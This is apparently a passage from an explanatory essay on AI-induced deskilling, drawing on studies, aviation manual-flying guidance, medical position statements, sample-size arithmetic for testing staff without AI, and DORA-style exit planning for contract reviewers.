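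That doesn't show that practising with AI made them better. The qualifying rounds probably removed most of the people who had let AI do the work for them, leaving those who had used it well. The paper therefore argues for such rounds as a way to sort people, whether or not they change how anyone practises. Unlike a contest, which can eliminate people who fail, an employer who tests trainees before giving them AI still has to teach them.

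Nobody seems to know how many cases trainees need to do unaided. They could skim a hundred contracts and learn little, so requiring them to pass a test is better than requiring a set number of cases. Someone has to supervise the test, because trainees may use AI secretly, as a third of the participants did in one pilot study of programmers. The employer also pays for months of slower work, while a senior lawyer has to catch the trainee's mistakes.

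### Tools that leave people some of the work

Software can encourage people to think for themselves without forbidding anything. *Designing Against Deskilling* (Maier, Schwabe and colleagues, 2026) studied 704 people who practised fraction arithmetic and then took a test without AI. During practice, most of them had an AI assistant that gave only general guidance unless they explicitly asked for more. Between problems, some of them saw feedback on how much help they had requested and what that meant for their skill, with a prompt to think about whether they understood the method. Some earned points for each correct answer: ten if they had used no AI or only general guidance, five if they had asked for an intermediate result, and one if they had asked for the full answer.

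The feedback roughly halved the odds that people asked for full answers (odds ratio 0.47) and raised the odds of success on the test (odds ratio 1.51). An improvement of that size would raise a score of 60 per cent to about 69 per cent. The points had no detectable effect on either outcome.

This is encouraging because the researchers assigned the feedback at random and people remained free to ask for answers. For contract reviewers, the equivalent might be a weekly message telling each reviewer how often she opened the AI's list before reading the contract, such as 46 times in her last 50 contracts. But the experiment was a short online exercise. People who see such a message every week may eventually stop reading it, and the reviewer with twenty contracts a day may agree with it but have no time to act on it.

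It is surprising that the points made no difference, because people in the puzzle experiment by Wu and colleagues asked for more help when they lost fewer points for it. A penalty may feel more pressing than a reward. Changing the points did not clearly improve what people could do alone in either study, so an employer shouldn't expect much from a small bonus for working without AI. Wu and colleagues suggest tools that prompt users for a first attempt, delay help or give only part of the answer, but they did not test these designs.

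OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all offer learning modes, which ask guiding questions instead of giving the solution. They resemble the hint-giving tutor in the Turkish school trial, which avoided the plain chatbot's apparent harm. However, Maier and colleagues cite research in which withholding answers discouraged weaker learners and made them rely on the system more, and other research in which people avoided the restrictions when they had access to an unrestricted assistant. Students can turn off a study mode or open another chatbot at any time. None of the three companies seems to have published how many people keep the mode on, particularly when a deadline is close.

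The effort may put people off. Maier and colleagues describe an experiment in which an AI asked people questions to draw out their own ideas instead of generating ideas for them. The ideas were as good and people felt the ideas were their own, but the work felt harder. An employer can deal with this better than a student can, by making the slower mode the default for trainees and giving them time for it. The software could then reduce its help as the trainees' unaided results improve. But if it measures their progress by work done with AI, it will withdraw help too early.

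### How often people need to practise

*Factors That Influence Skill Decay and Retention* (Arthur, Bennett and colleagues, 1998) combined the results of 53 earlier publications on how people perform after a period without practice. The longer the period, the more their performance fell, and after more than a year it was about 1.4 standard deviations below its level at the end of training. If scores follow a bell curve, the average person would then do worse than about 92 per cent of people who had just finished training. People lost more skill at mental tasks than at physical ones, and more at tasks that called for accuracy than at those that called for speed.

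Contract review is a mental task that requires accuracy, the kind of task on which skill faded most. But these figures describe people who had stopped doing the task altogether and had often only recently learned it. A reviewer with twenty years' experience who still reads the clauses her AI flags should lose her skill more slowly, so 1.4 standard deviations would be the wrong forecast for her.

An FAA advisory committee made a similar mistake when it cited the simulator study of Boeing 747 pilots to support its claim that cognitive skills such as navigation "erode quickly if not practiced" (ACT ARC, 2016). The study tested each pilot only once, many years into a career with automation, so it could show that the pilots navigated badly but not how quickly their skills had declined.

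Short, frequent practice seems to maintain skills better than an annual refresher. In *Optimal Training Frequency for Acquisition and Retention of High-Quality CPR Skills* (2019), Anderson, Sebaldt and colleagues randomly assigned health-care staff to brief practice in cardiopulmonary resuscitation (CPR) at different intervals. After a year, 58 per cent of those who practised monthly performed excellent CPR, compared with 26 per cent of those who practised every three months, 21 per cent every six months and 15 per cent every twelve months. The monthly result comes from only 26 people, who may have been the most motivated. CPR is also a brief physical routine, so the findings may not apply to reading contracts or scans, for which nobody has run a similar trial.

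Suppose the contract reviewer nevertheless spends half a day a month working without AI. Over a year that is six days, in which she finishes 36 contracts instead of 120. At $60 a contract, she loses about $5,000 in fees, less than two per cent of what she brings in. Some of those 36 contracts will contain faults that she misses and the AI would have caught. Running the AI on them before they go out removes most of that risk and shows her what she missed.

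### Manual flying

Airlines have more experience than anyone of scheduling practice without automation, but they disagree about it. The FAA lists its 2022 guidance as still active. The guidance does not bind airlines, except where it repeats existing rules such as the list of manoeuvres for training. It recommends that airlines permit and encourage pilots to fly by hand on ordinary flights, sometimes for the whole departure or arrival and perhaps for the entire flight. Captains should decide when, based on the weather, traffic, time of day and how tired or experienced the crew is. Pilots should also practise with different parts of the automation off, since a real failure may disable only some of them.

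The FAA advises against quotas, such as ten hours of manual flying a month, unless scientific evidence supports the number. A pilot short of the quota near the end of the month might switch off the autopilot on a stormy night to meet it. Pilots could also meet the quota with easy flying in calm weather, which may do little to maintain the skills that fade fastest.

European guidance is more cautious. EASA's *Manual Flight Training and Operations* (2025) encourages airlines to include manual flying in training and, "when feasible", on ordinary flights, but calls for a careful assessment of the conditions first. Its recommendations are not mandatory either. EASA reports that European airlines' policies range from requiring full automation except during take-off and landing to encouraging pilots to disconnect it whenever possible below a certain altitude. RASG-PA, a safety group for the Americas,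 also published advice on encouraging manual flying in *Manual Flight Operations* (2024).

Guidance does not ensure that pilots practise flying by hand. In a survey of just over twenty airlines, reported by Halldale, 30 per cent admitted knowing little about how well their pilots fly manually. Some respondents said that many airlines discourage or forbid manual flying with passengers aboard, and that inexperienced pilots practise less than experienced ones. Most respondents favoured practice on real flights, because simulators are forgiving and leave out fatigue, changing traffic and real surprise. They disagreed about whether to make it compulsory.

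EASA wants airlines to monitor flight data for signs that manual flying is making flights less precise, even though some pilots avoid practice because they fear that monitoring. A company that tests its reviewers could reduce such fear by not using practice results to decide pay and promotion, or by showing managers only the team's average, as long as someone still contacts any reviewer who is doing badly.

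### What medical bodies advise

Medical organisations have begun to recommend practice without AI, but mostly do not say how much. *Shaping the Future of AI in Organ Transplantation*, a position paper of the European Society for Organ Transplantation, recommends periodic "AI-off" practice and training that maintains hands-on judgement and teaches clinicians to question AI output. Researchers at University College London and Moorfields Eye Hospital worked with Lufthansa safety experts on a more specific proposal. According to Ophthalmology Times' *Using medical AI as ‘autopilot’ risks deskilling of clinicians* (2026), the proposal includes minimum requirements for unaided practice and monitoring after hospitals start using an AI, by analogy with checks on pilots' manual flying.

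US airlines have to train and check pilots on specific manoeuvres by hand, but the FAA warns against setting minimum hours of manual flying that nobody has validated. Hospitals have no validated minimum for unaided procedures either. Requiring endoscopists to show they can still find adenomas without AI would therefore follow the aviation model more closely than requiring them to do twenty unaided procedures a quarter.

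*Artificial intelligence in echocardiography* (Bennett, Wild and colleagues, 2026) is a position statement for the British Society of Echocardiography, whose members examine hearts with ultrasound. Bennett, Wild and colleagues name deskilling as a risk. To counter it, they propose education in data literacy, interpreting AI models and quality assurance, and they want clinicians to keep the final decision. The society plans webinars, online courses and workshops.

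Those courses would help people supervise AI but would not keep them in practice at measuring a heart themselves when the model was down. The patients Bennett and colleagues consulted seem to have wanted more, because they worried about whether staff would keep the same training, knowledge and competence, particularly for times when the AI was inaccurate or unavailable.

El Tarhouny and Farghaly's opinion article, *Deskilling dilemma* (2026), goes further for trainees. It recommends scheduled sessions without digital aids and says that teachers should assess how trainees reason as well as whether they reach the right answer. El Tarhouny and Farghaly accept some inefficiency and risk in these sessions because difficulty is part of learning. But if the sessions involve real patients, those patients bear much of the risk, while the trainee and her future patients benefit.

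### Practising on real patients

The colonoscopy results give a rough idea of the risk. Without AI, doctors might miss adenomas that it would have revealed in about three of every hundred patients, based on the Polish clinics, or about eight, based on the randomised trials. Some adenomas become cancer, though most never do.

Patients may also get worse care when clinicians measure heart ultrasounds without AI, which can make the measurements more consistent. Bennett and colleagues report that observers can differ by up to 14 per cent either way when they measure how much blood the heart pumps out with each beat. A wrong measurement may needlessly delay chemotherapy for a patient whose drugs can damage the heart. More generally, *From de‐skilling to up‐skilling*, an article on AI and the modern physician, points to a growing number of publications in which AI models, and clinicians using them,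 outperform clinicians alone.

Working without AI could also become a legal problem. *Artificial Intelligence in Gynecology and Obstetrics*, a review of legal and ethical issues, notes that once guidelines include a validated tool, a doctor who unreasonably fails to use it could face criticism. The doctor must still exercise independent judgement, which is hard without skill. A hospital that schedules sessions without AI would therefore need a written policy explaining why they are reasonable.

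Medicine lets trainees learn on patients on the grounds that doctors can't be trained any other way and a supervisor can step in. The same argument applies to practicing without AI when the skill can't be learned otherwise and something protects the patient. The AI could provide that protection by checking the doctor's work. A radiologist could read a scan alone and then see the AI's findings before signing the report. In colonoscopy, the AI could run silently and show its findings before the doctor withdraws the camera, though going back for a second look would lengthen the procedure.

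The argument is weaker for experienced doctors who could keep up the skill on recorded cases. Practising on recordings harms nobody, and a teacher can choose difficult cases whose answers are known. Recordings don't give practice in handling a camera or an anxious patient, but if the skill at risk is recognising a flat, pale growth, they should be the first choice. When practice requires real cases, hospitals could choose low-risk ones and ask patients for consent.

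### Testing people without the AI

An employer who tests reviewers too lightly may conclude that nothing has changed. Suppose a reviewer judges 50 clauses without AI and gets 90 per cent right. The 95 per cent margin of error is roughly

1.96 × √(0.9 × 0.1/50) ≈ 0.08

Her true accuracy could therefore be anywhere from about 82 to 98 per cent. With a range that wide, a six-point fall, the size of the one in the Polish colonoscopy study, could easily go unnoticed.

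Comparing two periods takes even more cases. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall from rate p₁ to rate p₂ at the usual 5 per cent significance level, the number of cases needed in each period is about

7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)]/(p₁ − p₂)²

To reliably detect a fall in the adenoma detection rate from 28.4 to 22.4 per cent, a clinic would need about 820 unaided colonoscopies from before it adopted AI and 820 from after. The Polish study had fewer in both periods, even with 19 doctors. A single doctor who did 300 unaided colonoscopies a year would need nearly three years for each period. A clinic that compared only 50 from each period would have about a one-in-ten chance of detecting the fall.

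A small team can learn more from the same effort by making the test harder. Most reviewers get routine clauses right even when they are out of practice, so those clauses are a poor test of lost skill. The team can plant subtle faults in old contracts and include sound clauses that look suspicious. The invented figures below illustrate the difference.

| Clauses in the test | Right before using AI | Right after a year with AI | Clauses needed in each period |
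|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 98% | 96% | About 1,140 |
| Difficult | 70% | 50% | About 90 |

Eight reviewers could reach 90 judgements by each judging 12 difficult clauses. The pooled result would describe the team rather than any one reviewer. The team should treat 90 as a minimum, because one tired reviewer may get several clauses wrong for the same reason. It should also count false alarms, since a reviewer who flags everything will find every planted fault. The team could also pool results over time. Four quarterly tests of 50 clauses at 90 per cent accuracy have a combined margin of about four points, but the result would take a year.

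Small tests are much better at showing that someone has fallen far below an acceptable standard than at measuring exactly how much skill they have lost. If the minimum is finding 65 per cent of faults and a reviewer finds only 20 of 50, her true rate is probably between 26 and 54 per cent, so she needs practice now.

Timed drills can reveal a loss of speed that accuracy scores miss. In the puzzle study, people who had used cheap AI help ended up about as accurate as the others but slower. A contract team could switch off the AI for a morning and count the contracts finished and the faults found. If a few reviewers work without it for two weeks, the team also learns how long relearning takes. For example, if they finish three contracts on the first day, five on the fifth and six from the eighth day on, the company can expect an outage to slow work for about a week and a half.

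The drills should include surprises. The FAA warns that pilots know many of the standard hand-flown exercises so well that passing them may not reflect their real skill. It suggests alternatives such as flying a visual approach from 20 miles out without steering guidance, automatic thrust or help from air traffic control. The contract reviewers could get an unfamiliar kind of lease and not be told what, if anything, is wrong with it.

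### Planning an exit

Since January 2025, the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act has required banks, insurers and other financial firms to have exit strategies for outside technology services that support critical or important functions. These services can include AI systems. The strategies must allow for the supplier failing, its service getting worse, or the contract ending.

A firm must be able to leave a supplier without disrupting its business, breaking its other regulatory duties or harming its service to clients. It has to identify alternatives and plan how to move the service and its data to another supplier or back in-house. It must also document the plan, test it sufficiently and review it from time to time. The contract must include a transition period during which the supplier keeps the service running.

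A company outside finance could use the same outline. For the contract reviewers, a useful plan would contain:

- the events that would make the company stop using the AI, such as a set fall in its accuracy on leases
- a written list of everything the AI does, including work that nobody asks it for
- the contracts that must go out within two days, and the standard they have to meet
- the names of reviewers who recently passed an unaided test
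- copies of templates, checklists and client notes stored outside the AI
- written permission from the insurer to send out contracts that no AI has checked
- a budget for the extra hours.

The accounting firm that replaced its fixed-asset software would have benefited most from the second item, because nobody there realised how much the software did. The names matter because the number of people in practice determines how much work the company can do at first. Forty reviewers with AI finish 800 contracts a day. If eight of them are in practice, those eight can finish 48 a day without it. Even when all forty have regained their skill, they will finish only 240 a day, so the company has to decide in advance which contracts go first.

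Many companies will want to meet such a requirement by signing up a second AI supplier. This is worth doing because a replacement can get work moving again within hours, but it doesn't help when both suppliers fail together, as several did in September 2026. It also doesn't help reviewers judge whether the replacement handles leases properly, which they would need to do the same week they switched.

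The European law's exit rules cover services and data but do not specifically require staff to be able to do the work by hand, so they can leave this gap open. A bank could pass a test of its plan by moving to the second AI for a day, even if nobody on the team could still find a faulty clause. To check whether reviewers still had that skill, the bank would have to give some of them a day's contracts with both systems switched off.
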